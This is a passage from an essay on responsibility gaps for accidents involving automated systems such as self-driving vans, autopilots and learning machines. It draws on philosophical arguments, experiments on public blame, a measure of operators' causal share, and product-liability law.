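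Designers, too, are responsible mainly through earlier choices. No engineer at Boeing could have done anything during the last minute of the flight to Amsterdam. Anyone who holds Boeing responsible for what it decided in 2004 must accept that earlier choices can also make operators responsible. Tracing therefore leads to whoever made a free and informed choice that removed control, whether a designer or an operator.

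### When designers could not have known either

The third premise credits designers and organisations with knowledge, and Matthias argues that they increasingly lack it. His concern is machines that learn. He describes how, as programming methods develop, the designer gradually loses control of what the machine does:

- In an ordinary program, she writes every instruction and can inspect it, so any error is hers.
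- In a neural network, the machine's knowledge lies in a mass of numerical weights that she cannot read, so she can only test how it behaves.
- In reinforcement learning, the machine improves by trial and error while people are using it. Some errors are unavoidable, because the machine learns from them.
- In genetic programming, a computer varies and selects programs until one works, so she has not even written the code.
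- A software agent or robot may act so far from her that she learns of a fault only much later.

One of Matthias's examples is a group of lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower. If there is a conference on the 34th floor, the lifts learn to wait there, and they have to adapt again when it ends. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the lifts to be responsible for it. He calls such cases the responsibility gap, and he expects the gap to widen because he thinks modern societies cannot do without these machines.

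A manufacturer that cannot predict an individual error may still know how often errors occur. A firm that sells brakes with a failure rate of one in a thousand doesn't know which cars will crash, but it chose to sell the brakes knowing that rate. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against error and so does not settle who is responsible. His reply seems hasty, since people are often held responsible for risks they chose to impose on others. He allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

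Many AI systems also do not learn during use. With a frozen model, like those at the Danish Business Authority, staff can test the version they will use. They may still be unable to explain its errors, but testing gives them a better idea of how many to expect.

How much designers could have known varies by case. They can calculate a braking distance in advance. Boeing knew by 2004 that a faulty altimeter could cut the engines' power. Schiaparelli's engineers, by contrast, had a model of the parachute that left out the effect that mattered. Matthias's argument is much stronger if designers could not have foreseen even the kind of failure that occurred.

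Grote's premise of partial non-controllability narrows this excuse. A firm that assumes from the start that it cannot fully control its system cannot later claim that it expected no surprises. It should be able to show what it did to limit the harm from failures it did not foresee, for instance by lowering speeds or checking for impossible readings. Expecting surprises in general justifies a duty to take precautions, but it does not make the firm blameworthy for every accident that happens despite them.

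Regulators face a similar difficulty. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that regulation normally assumes firms can predict, and therefore control, the risks they create. Autonomous AI may make this assumption increasingly unworkable, though regulators can still hold firms accountable for such systems in other ways.

### Can people choose to close the gap?

Johnson objects that Matthias treats the gap as a result of the technology, when it would take two human decisions to create one. People would have to release machines that nobody understands or controls, and also accept that nobody answers for them. They could do the first without the second. She adds that technology does not develop along a fixed path, because funders, regulators, companies and the public all influence it. In 2012, for instance, a report for the US Department of Defense suggested that work on military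 robots should focus less on autonomy and more on supporting human decisions.

Johnson would keep humans responsible because this pressures developers to make their machines safe. Her argument is more convincing for accountability than for blame. A parliament can require a firm to explain its machine's behaviour to a regulator, but no law can make an engineer blameworthy for overlooking something they could not have known.

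Matthias and Johnson may therefore both be right about different things. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) credits Santoni de Sio and Mecacci with identifying four types of gap: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability, and active responsibility, which is the duty to prevent harm. Matthias's argument is mainly about culpability, and a society can leave that gap open while closing the others.

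In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) suggest that someone could accept responsibility in advance. They are replying to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who imagined military robots that choose their own goals. Sparrow thought it unfair to punish a programmer or commander for what such a robot does, and pointless to punish a machine that cannot suffer, so he concluded that armies should not use these robots. Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high rank, such as a president or general, sign a "blank check" for whatever the robots do, and that nobody deploy the robots unless someone signs. They compare the signer to a ship's captain, who answers for her officers' conduct even when nobody can trace it to anything she did. The signer must consent freely and know what she is agreeing to. In return, she gets the prestige of her office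 and the credit if the robots do well.

In the case of the van, a director of the delivery company might agree to answer for every crash that the driver could not have prevented. The director would have good reason to ask the engineers where such crashes could happen, and to lower the speed limit there. Asking the driver to agree to this instead would not meet Champagne and Tonkens's conditions, because the driver did not decide to use the van and might lose her job if she refused.

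A promise to accept blame does not by itself make someone blameworthy, any more than offering to serve a friend's prison sentence makes someone guilty of the friend's crime. But the director would also have authorised the van knowing it had these limits, and that decision was within her control. The promise mainly makes it harder for her to deny later that the decision was hers.

Promises also need enforcing. In December 2021 the Pentagon said it would punish nobody for a mistaken drone strike in Kabul that had killed ten civilians, including seven children. The strike did not involve an autonomous weapon, but the decision suggests that an army may be reluctant to punish its own officers, whatever they have signed.

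### Is there a gap at all?

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, because moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process. Kiener reaches a similar conclusion from his account of answerability. If a self-driving lorry kills someone, the people who wrote its software, tested it, checked that it met the rules, designed its displays and used it may all have had a duty to guard against such harm. He thinks the practical difficulty is that too many people are answerable. But people can be answerable without being to blame, so a victim's family may find that everyone can explain their part and nobody is at fault.

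*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* accepts that responsibility gaps exist but argues that some are welcome. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that autonomous weapons are a concern only if they leave a larger gap than human soldiers do, since a soldier who kills civilians by mistake often commits no crime either. *Countering the humans vs AWS narrative and the inevitable accountability gaps* (2025) replies that the existing gap is not inevitable, and that human and autonomous warfare are hard to compare cleanly.

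Heller's comparison is a useful check on arguments about cars, because human drivers also kill people without being at fault. But a lorry driver's bad luck affects one lorry, while a design flaw can recur in every vehicle built to that design. The designer can also study the first accident and correct the flaw, so it is reasonable to expect more explanation from her than from an unlucky driver.

Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that much of this debate repeats older disputes about the nature of responsibility, including how far it depends on "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude. The two sides may talk past each other because they mean different things by responsibility. Someone who thinks it requires a fitting target for resentment will find gaps where someone who thinks it requires only a person who can answer questions will find none.

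### Many hands

Even if a firm knew enough, it may be impossible to say which of its employees should be held accountable. Porter and colleagues call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people influence a system that it is very hard to trace responsibility to individuals accurately or fairly. Machines add to the problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes, people and technology share tasks and affect each other, which makes it harder to establish what each person contributed.

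Suppose three managers must decide whether to release the van. They agree that it needs good enough sensors and good enough brakes.

| Manager | Are the sensors good enough? | Are the brakes good enough? | Release the van? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote on each requirement separately, the sensors and the brakes both pass and the firm releases the van, although two of the three managers oppose the release. The brakes then fail and someone dies. Ben can say that he voted against the brakes, and Carla can say that she opposed the release. Ana wanted the release, but she could not have made it happen alone.

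Situations like this are known as discursive dilemmas. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a result about them by Braham and van Hees. On their account, a person is responsible only if she failed to take the action that would have been most effective in preventing the outcome. They showed that a group procedure of this kind can avoid both responsibility gaps and "fragmentation" only if one person dictates the decision. Roughly, fragmentation means that different people are responsible for different features of the outcome.

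Firms can accept fragmentation, as Johnson does in her approach to many hands. She would ask each group about its own contribution, such as whether the design was adequate, the parts met their specifications and the instructions were clear. Or firms can give one person the final say on releasing the van. That person would resemble Champagne and Tonkens's captain, except that her power to stop the release would give her real control over what she answers for. But she may understand the brakes less well than the specialists she can overrule.

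The firm as a whole can also be held accountable. Porter and colleagues treat institutions as capable of moral and legal responsibility, unlike AI systems, which cannot choose to act otherwise. The delivery company could then owe an explanation for a bad decision even if no employee contributed enough to it to deserve blame.

### Meaningful human control

Designers can also try to ensure in advance that someone will be able to answer for a failure. This is the aim of "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in 2013, and by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks, but it still has no universally accepted definition.

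Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave the idea a philosophical basis in 2018 by adapting a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is her own and responds to reasons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues explain the two resulting conditions in *Meaningful human control* (2021).

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons in a situation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not humidity. A van that meets the condition slows down near a school because children might run into the road. Uber's test car did not meet it in Tempe, because its design did not account for people crossing the road outside a crossing.

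The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand it well enough to answer for it, which means knowing, both technically and morally, what it can do and how it might affect the world. Despite its name, the condition has little to do with tracing a drunk driver's blame back to the first drink.

Neither condition requires that the operator can intervene at the moment of danger. The F-16's collision-avoidance system plausibly meets both while the pilot is unconscious. It pulls up to save his life, it is designed not to interfere when he is flying low on purpose, and its designers understood how it works. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control in a region where its operator has no control. This is compatible with Grote's premise, but it makes the term easy to misuse, because a carmaker could truthfully advertise meaningful human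 control to a driver who has no chance of stopping the car.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the two conditions into four properties for designers to aim at. The system should have explicit moral and technical limits on where it operates. The people and the AI should represent the situation in compatible ways. A person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. Clear links should connect the AI's actions to people who know they are responsible for them.

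Matching responsibility to ability and authority is the most relevant of these to operators. A driver who may brake at any time but sees the obstacle too late has authority without ability. An engineer who has found a flaw but is not allowed to delay the release has the ability to act but not the authority. Grote and the aerospace engineer Guy Boy similarly treat authority as having two sides, control over a task and accountability for it. A company that holds the driver accountable for crashes she cannot prevent has given her accountability without control. Flemisch and colleagues point out that a person's ability to control a system depends heavily on the design of the system and its surroundings. So whoever decides that design also partly decides what the operator can fairly answer for.

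A firm might meet the tracing condition because one junior engineer understands the system, even if nobody consults that engineer. A firm that never tried to understand its system would fail the condition, and it would be perverse if this ignorance protected it from blame. The conditions therefore work better as duties than as tests of guilt. People who decide to release a system that nobody understands can be held accountable for that decision.

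### Accidents that may be nobody's fault

All of this assumes that looking for someone to hold accountable is useful. *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (Kropp and Renner, 2026) argues that responsibility arises from the relationships between people, machines and institutions, and that we cannot assign it to separate actors. In one example, a boy with compulsive hand-washing is offered a wristband that detects stress. His therapists depend on his parents, on technicians and on sensor data that they only partly understand, so none of them controls the treatment. This explains well how harm might come about. But if the wristband gave false readings, the boy's parents would still need to know who had to correct them.

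Participants in the 2011 NeTWork workshop that Grote and Weyer organised raised a more practical objection. According to Marsden's summary, they largely agreed that some systemic accidents cannot meaningfully be attributed to anyone, and that looking for someone to blame makes it harder to learn from them.

The case for this view is strong. A complex accident may result from many decisions that were each reasonable at the time, and punishing the last person in the sequence leaves the other causes in place. Learning also depends on what people are willing to report, and people who expect punishment have one more reason not to report a fault, especially if they made a mistake while dealing with it. Boeing underestimated the altimeter problem partly because pilots seldom reported it, though they may have had reasons other than fear of punishment.

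Yet the same report calls for moving accountability from operators to designers and organisations. These positions fit together much better if accountability means a duty to explain and justify. If it meant blame, they would conflict, because there would be no blame to move when an accident is nobody's fault. A manufacturer can open its records to investigators and correct its design without being found guilty, and insurance or a no-fault scheme can compensate the victims.

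Some tension remains between accountability and learning because Bovens's definition of accountability includes possible consequences, which organisations fear as much as pilots do. Boeing, for instance, objected to the Dutch Safety Board's draft report. Moving accountability to manufacturers could therefore make them more defensive. This may damage learning even more than pilots hiding their mistakes, because a manufacturer can withhold what it knows about a whole fleet.

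Regulators can reduce this risk by punishing people more severely for concealment, or for failing to act on known hazards, than for honest mistakes. An engineer who reports a flaw early would then be safer than one who keeps quiet. This would also preserve the difference between accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented and those that merely had many causes. Uber's crash had many causes, but they included safety decisions that the company had plenty of time to consider.

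Schiaparelli is a better candidate for an accident without a culprit, because its engineers did not know that their model was incomplete. But nobody had tested the saturated sensor. The inquiry could identify that omission and recommend changes for the next mission without deciding whether any one engineer was to blame.

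## Do people blame the party that had control?

After an accident, the public may blame someone who doesn't deserve it or excuse someone who does. Aviation has a long record of whom people blame, because pilots have shared the work of flying with machines for more than a century.

### How pilots kept the blame

In 1947 a US military aircraft flew from Newfoundland to England under automatic control while most of the crew played cards and read books. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, use this flight to illustrate how automation gradually took over the work of flying. They argue that accountability for accidents nevertheless stayed mostly with pilots and airlines instead of shifting to the makers of autopilots.

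American regulations partly explain this. They make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, even when automated equipment is flying it. They also require autopilots to leave the pilot time to correct a malfunction after recognising it. The pilot gets three seconds while climbing, cruising or descending, and one second while manoeuvring or approaching a runway. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported these times.

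Courts sometimes blamed pilots for leaving the autopilot off. In a 1975 case, a small aeroplane crashed while trying to land in the turbulence behind a large jet. The court blamed the pilot for misusing his instruments and for not using an autopilot that would have corrected for the turbulence. In 1962, a claim against the autopilot maker Bendix failed, although the autopilot's design may have let a crew switch it off without noticing. Bendix's manual had warned that this could happen.

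Other cases went against companies. In 1968 a California appeals court overturned a verdict in favour of an airline whose autopilot had malfunctioned and injured a passenger, and required the airline to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. Another appeals court upheld a verdict against an aircraft manufacturer. Plaintiffs in the early autopilot cases typically sued airlines, so a pilot could take the blame for a crash while the airline faced the claim for damages.

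Accident investigators also tended to blame pilots. In 1934 both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed shortly after take-off. The official probable cause was the pilot's failure to try the right fuel tank, even though the fuel gauge had not worked properly and his supervisors had never established how much fuel the aircraft used. Investigators also attributed most US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 to crew error. This is weaker evidence of unfairness, because if automation and better engineering prevent many other kinds of accident, crew errors will cause a larger share of those that remain.

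### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator takes the moral and legal blame for something she had limited control over, which protects the technology rather than the person operating it.

One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. After a blockage in the pipes, the reactor shut itself down as planned. A relief valve then opened to release pressure but jammed, and cooling water drained out. No instrument showed the operators directly how much water was left, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

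Two weeks later, a front-page *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made the accident much worse, but the control room had misled them, and the plant's managers had known for weeks about the filters that caused the blockage. A presidential commission described these wider problems but also concluded that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

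Part of Elish's explanation is that regulators certify automation software by itself, although in practice it works only in combination with a person. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If a poor handover between the two then causes an accident, the autopilot has met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

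She also warns that designers can build a crumple zone into a product. In 2015 Tesla proposed that drivers approve each automated lane change with the turn signal. This might give drivers a useful chance to check their mirrors. But if they routinely approve whatever the car suggests, their approval makes them look responsible for decisions they hardly influenced.

Not every operator becomes a crumple zone. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to patients in six known accidents. When technicians typed commands quickly, a software error could make the machine report that it had not delivered a dose when it had. The *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline. Elish suggests that the technicians were protected because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had placed the fault with the manufacturer, and because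 they had no way of knowing about the malfunction except from patients who felt pain.

These cases show that operators can be blamed for failures that other people helped cause, but not how often this happens, because Elish chose them to illustrate her idea. She studies how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, not who is legally liable. Early blame does not always last. News reports in 2012 focused on the pilots of Air France 447, but in 2026 an appeals court convicted the airline and Airbus. The Uber crash in Tempe fits Elish's idea better. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault, and the safety driver later became the only person convicted. She was not just a scapegoat, though, because she had been looking away from the road.

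To test whether control affects whom people blame, researchers need to compare crashes that differ only in who had control. They can do this with invented crashes.

### When the car and the driver both make a mistake

Awad and Levine (2020) ran five studies in which people read about a car that killed a pedestrian. In most versions, one driver operated the car while a second monitored the first and could override its decisions. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 on measures such as blameworthiness.

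In some stories, the first driver was on a safe course and the second swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake. In the first study, they rated the driver at fault about 64 points higher on blame than the other driver, and it made no reliable difference whether the driver at fault was a human or a machine.

In other stories, the first driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in. Both had now made a mistake, and participants rated the human higher than the machine in every study:

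| Study | Participants | How much higher they rated the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic stories | 786 | 16.9 points |
| 2. Repeat, with single-driver cars for comparison | 382 | 17.5 points |
| 3. Choice between killing one pedestrian and killing five | 389 | 3.6 points |
| 4. Stories written as newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 points |
| 5. Repeat of study 4 with a representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

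The difference arose mainly because people judged the machine less harshly when there was also a human in the car. In the second study, participants gave a fully automated car an average rating of 75.6 for failing to swerve. For the same failure, the machine's rating fell to 59.5 when it had a human as its backup, and to 48.5 when it was the backup.

The fifth study is the best guide to public opinion. It found a small but statistically reliable difference of 2.6 points, which gives little support to the idea that Americans in general strongly favour machines over drivers. The fourth and fifth studies used similar stories, so the smaller difference in the fifth probably reflects who took part.

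These studies also tested one aspect of control, which is who had the last chance to prevent the death. That was always the second driver, but it made little difference to the ratings in most of the studies. In the second study, participants even rated the second driver about 7 points lower than the first. The stories did not vary how much time or warning the human had, so they cannot show whether people excuse a driver who had no real chance to act.

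### Whether people excuse a driver who is less able to act

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) addressed this question more directly in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and analysed answers from the 238 who passed the attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories about Robyn, whose car had driven itself well for a long time. When the car met a situation it could not handle, it asked her to take over immediately. She failed to, and the car crashed.

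In one story, Robyn had been watching the road attentively. In the others, she had looked for a podcast, read the news on the car's screen, wondered briefly about dinner or daydreamed about a holiday. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how aware she was, how able she was to take control, and how responsible she, the car and its manufacturer were for the crash.

Participants understood that distraction made Robyn less able to act, but this did not lead them to hold her less responsible. In the study's statistical model, they rated her awareness about 46 points lower when she was distracted, and they thought a less aware driver was less able to take control. After adjusting for awareness and ability, her estimated responsibility was about 15 points higher when she was distracted. The car's responsibility rating was about 65 points below hers and the manufacturer's about 56 points below, and neither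 rose when she was less able to act.

The study cannot rule out a modest effect of ability. The model's best estimate is that participants would rate a driver 3.5 points less responsible if they rated her 50 points less able. The 99 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.5 points more responsible to 11.5 points less, so even at the end most favourable to the driver, a large loss of ability would excuse her only slightly.

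It may be reasonable not to excuse a driver who reads the news, because she has given up her own control, much like the drunk driver in the last section. The daydreamer is a better test, because people do not usually choose to let their minds wander, and long periods of monitoring encourage it. Participants held her about as responsible as the driver who chose to do something else. Many argued that she had agreed to supervise the car and should have expected it to fail. The few who mentioned that people are easily distracted or slow to react held her less responsible.

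Beckers and colleagues did not tell participants about the research on how automation affects attention, and they leave open whether doing so would change people's minds. Most participants also had little experience with such cars; 137 had never driven one and another 64 had rarely done so. Their views may therefore reflect what they knew about ordinary driving, where a driver who looks away is usually at fault.

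Beckers and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which the public mainly blamed the vehicle or its maker when the occupant had no way to intervene, such as an override button, steering wheel or pedals. The public therefore seems to care more about whether a driver has controls than about whether she can use them in time. By this standard, a brake pedal would be enough to make the delivery driver responsible, even for a crash she could not have prevented.

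Awad and Levine expect similar patterns of blame where doctors, judges or factory workers share decisions with machines, but they tested only cars, and blame may work differently in other kinds of work. They also describe a case that seems to show the opposite pattern. American judges often consult risk scores when deciding whether to release someone before trial. After one such decision, the public focused on the algorithm and not on the judge, who had far more time to think than a driver does.

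### Blame, cause and compensation

Someone might blame the delivery driver for a crash, think the van's software was the main cause, and want the delivery company to pay. A single question about who was responsible cannot separate these opinions.

Beckers and colleagues asked about responsibility in general so that participants could consider its legal, causal and moral aspects together. Their results therefore cannot show which aspects participants had in mind. Awad and Levine asked separate questions in their first three studies about how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, but combined the answers in their main analysis. Neither group asked who should compensate the victim.

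Awad and Levine nevertheless predict that juries would be too lenient towards carmakers when the car and the driver both make mistakes, and they suggest that federal safety rules may be needed. Such rules may be sensible for other reasons, but the experiments support the prediction only indirectly. A juror hears expert evidence and instructions from a judge, and the injured person may be suing a company with far more money than the driver. Someone who blames the driver slightly more might still want the company to pay.

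### Measuring an operator's causal share

These experiments record opinions, but they do not measure how much influence the operator really had. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes calculating this from how uncertain the final action remains once we know everything the automation did. The operator's share is zero if the automation's output always determines the action, and 100 per cent if the output gives no information about the action.

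They measure uncertainty with entropy, a quantity from information theory. If X is an action with possible values x, each with probability p(x), its entropy is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The result is in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of zero. Suppose an automated aid gives advice Y, and the operator then chooses the final action X. Her causal share is:

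share = H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about her action that remains once we know the advice, and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the action and the advice taken together.

For example, an inspector checks 1,000 factory parts with the help of an aid that recommends rejecting 500 and accepting 500. She overrules it on 50 parts of each kind, so she also rejects 500 and accepts 500. Her actions are evenly split, which makes H(X) one bit. Whatever the aid recommends, she follows it 90 per cent of the time and departs from it 10 per cent of the time:

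H(X|Y) = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47

Dividing by one bit gives a share of about 0.47. This does not mean that she decided 47 per cent of the cases against the aid, since she overruled it on only 10 per cent. The share rises steeply at first because even occasional departures make her actions much harder to predict from the advice:

| How often she departs from the advice | Her causal share |
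|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

In the last row, the inspector always does the opposite of what the aid recommends. The formula gives her no share, even though she changes every outcome, because anyone who knows the advice can predict exactly what she will do. It measures how independent her actions are of the automation, which is not quite the same as how much difference she makes.

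If an operator is rational and wants the same results as the aid's designers, her share depends mainly on how well she and the aid can each tell two kinds of case apart, such as sound and defective parts. Douer and Meyer express this ability as the distance between the two kinds in standard deviations. In their example of a weapon that identifies targets, the human's share falls below 20 per cent when the automation's ability is more than twice hers, even if she makes every final decision. Her share is the same whether she must approve each attack or can only stop it, provided she makes the same choices. A rule that keeps a human "in the loop" may therefore give her very little influence.

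The calculation assumes that the system's behaviour is stable over time and that the operator knows how good the aid is. It also leaves out how long decisions take. This is a serious limitation for regions beyond human control, where an operator may know what to do but have no time to do it.

### How people judge their own share

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the calculated share of responsibility with people's behaviour and with how responsible they felt. Sixty students acted as quality inspectors and judged whether rectangles on a screen were "intact" or "defective". Defective items were generally longer, but the two groups overlapped in length, so nobody could always be right. The experimenters made the task easier for half the students by reducing the overlap.

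Each student worked with two aids in turn. The good aid classified 87 per cent of items correctly and the weak aid 69 per cent. By design, strong students working alone could do about as well as the good aid, and weak students about as well as the weak aid. Afterwards, the students answered questions about how much they had relied on each aid, and the experimenters converted their answers into a responsibility score from 1 to 7.

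| Student and aid | Predicted share | Measured share | Self-rated responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong student, weak aid | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Weak student, weak aid | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Strong student, good aid | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak student, good aid | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |

The students' ratings follow the same order as their measured shares, so on average they had a reasonable sense of when they contributed more. Their ratings depended most on how good they thought the aid was, and less on how much they had influenced the decisions. But the questions were about reliance on the aid, so the ratings don't show whether students thought they would deserve blame for a mistake.

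Weak students with the good aid made the largest error. They should have followed it almost always, but they overestimated their own ability and kept nearly four times the predicted share of the decisions. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and always following the aid. A larger human share of the decisions can therefore make a system perform worse, so it is not a good goal in itself.

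The experimenters also asked whether another person using the aid would remain responsible for the classification. For the good aid, weak students answered 4.3 out of 7 on average, slightly above the middle of the scale, although they rated their own contribution at only 2.5. The two scores come from different questions, so they are not strictly comparable, but they fit the idea that people can regard someone as responsible for a job even when a machine makes most of the decisions.

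### Why a causal share is not a share of blame

Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from moral and legal responsibility, and from the duties that come with a role. They measure causal responsibility as an average over many decisions, whereas people usually assign blame for a single decision. The inspector's average share of 0.47 doesn't show whether she followed or overruled the aid's advice on the part that later failed.

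They contrast their measure with an earlier one that looks back at a single event. The earlier measure gives each party a share of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change for that party's action to make a difference. If either the van's software or its driver could have prevented a crash by braking, and neither did, N is zero for both and each gets a share of 1. If the van was going too fast for the driver's braking to help, and only the company's choice of speed would have had to change, her share is one half. The earlier measure captures a single crash better, but it still leaves out what the driver knew and what her duties were.

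An operator can even reduce her causal share by neglecting her duty. An inspector who stops looking at the parts and accepts every recommendation from the aid has a share of zero. If a low share excused her, she could escape blame by not doing her job. An inspector who checks every part carefully and finds that the aid is always right also has a share of zero, although she has done everything her employer asked. A third inspector, who tosses a coin for each part, could have a share of 1.

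The designer can also change the operator's share without changing her job or her effort. Suppose the designer of the good aid makes it far more cautious, so that it catches 99.6 per cent of defective items but wrongly flags 65 per cent of sound ones. According to Douer and Meyer, a weak student's best share would then rise from 12 to 73 per cent, because she could no longer rely on the aid's warnings. It would be strange if this made her six times as blameworthy for a mistake.

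If the inspector's share is 12 per cent, the other 88 per cent reflects how closely her actions follow the aid's output. That output depends on the parts that arrive and how the factory has set up the aid, as well as on the designer's choices, so the 88 per cent does not automatically belong to the designer.

The measure is more useful before an accident, when a firm is deciding what to ask of its operators. If a factory calculates a share of 12 per cent for its inspectors, it should not count on them to catch many of the aid's mistakes. It could give them information that the aid lacks, or stop describing them as the people in control.

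## How does the law divide liability?

If the people in the broken-down car sue after the delivery van hits them, the court will apply legal doctrines rather than calculate anyone's causal share in Douer and Meyer's sense. Each doctrine sets out what injured people must prove and against whom. If they cannot prove it, they usually bear the loss themselves. When no human had control at the moment of the crash, who pays often depends on which doctrine applies.

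### What the injured person has to prove

Under negligence law, injured people must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable kind of harm. If the broken-down car came into view only 50 metres ahead, the van's driver was not careless, because nobody could have stopped in time. The injured people must then look for earlier carelessness, perhaps in the following distance the engineers chose or the speed the delivery company set. Most of the evidence will be in the files of the delivery company and the engineers' company.

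Machine learning makes negligence harder to prove. *AB 316* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warns that machine-learning systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor users foresee. Courts may then struggle to apply doctrines that depend on foreseeable harm and blameworthy conduct.

In a product liability claim, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out the two tests Florida courts use for a defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced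 the risk and the product is not reasonably safe without that design.

The risk-utility test partly reintroduces negligence, because a jury that compares two designs also judges the designer's choice between them. The consumer-expectations test can be easier for the injured person to satisfy. For example, if a van drives itself into a stationary car in clear weather, a jury may not need an expert to explain the van's software.

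Under the purest form of strict liability, the injured person has to prove only that the defendant's activity caused the harm. Lawyers often call product liability "strict" because carelessness is irrelevant, but it is less strict than this because the injured person must also prove a defect. German road traffic law is closer to the pure form, since the keeper of a vehicle, here the delivery company, must pay for injuries the vehicle causes even if nobody did anything wrong. The keeper's liability is capped, and there is an exception for events such as natural disasters.

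| Doctrine | What the injured people must prove | Main difficulty if no human had control |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused foreseeable harm | The operator was not careless, so they must find earlier carelessness |
| Product liability | A defect that caused the harm | They may need expert evidence about a system nobody fully understands |
| Strict liability | That the activity caused the harm | Few, but it applies only to activities that the law singles out |

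### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, allows a development-risks defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect in time.

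Because the test is objective, a firm's own ignorance is no defence. The Schiaparelli lander hurt nobody, but its design error shows how the defence would work. After the crash, a more detailed NASA model of the parachute revealed the problem. If specialists could have built such a model before the launch, the defect was discoverable and the defence would fail. It would also fail if the firm had already discussed the fault, as Boeing had with its altimeters.

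The directive also covers software that changes after the sale. The relevant knowledge includes what becomes known while the manufacturer still controls the product, and a manufacturer that can supply updates still has control. A carmaker may therefore lose the defence if researchers discover a flaw three years after the sale and the company does not fix it. Manufacturers can also normally escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if it came from software within their control or from a missing safety update. This makes it hard for the maker of a learning system to escape liability by blaming what the system learned after the sale.

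Matthias argued that a manufacturer may know how often a learning machine fails without being able to predict any particular failure. An English court faced a similar problem in 2001 in *A v National Blood Authority*, a case about patients infected with hepatitis C by blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but they had no test to identify which bags. The judge rejected the defence because doctors knew about the risk. By the same reasoning, a firm that knows its camera software misreads one object in a thousand could not use the defence just because it could not predict which one.

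The defence is more plausible when nobody had imagined the kind of failure that occurred. Its supporters argue that liability cannot make firms take a precaution that nobody could have identified, and that it may discourage them from developing useful products. But without liability, the injured person bears the whole loss, which the manufacturer could have spread across everyone who buys the product. Liability also gives firms a reason to look for unknown defects. The directive lets EU member states keep existing laws that exclude the defence, but any new exclusion must cover specific kinds of product, serve the public interest and go no further than necessary.

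### Immunity for the person in the driving seat

The British *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* comes close to Grote's proposal. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to control a self-driving vehicle but is not controlling it. That person is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives, so prosecutors cannot charge her with running a red light if the vehicle runs one.

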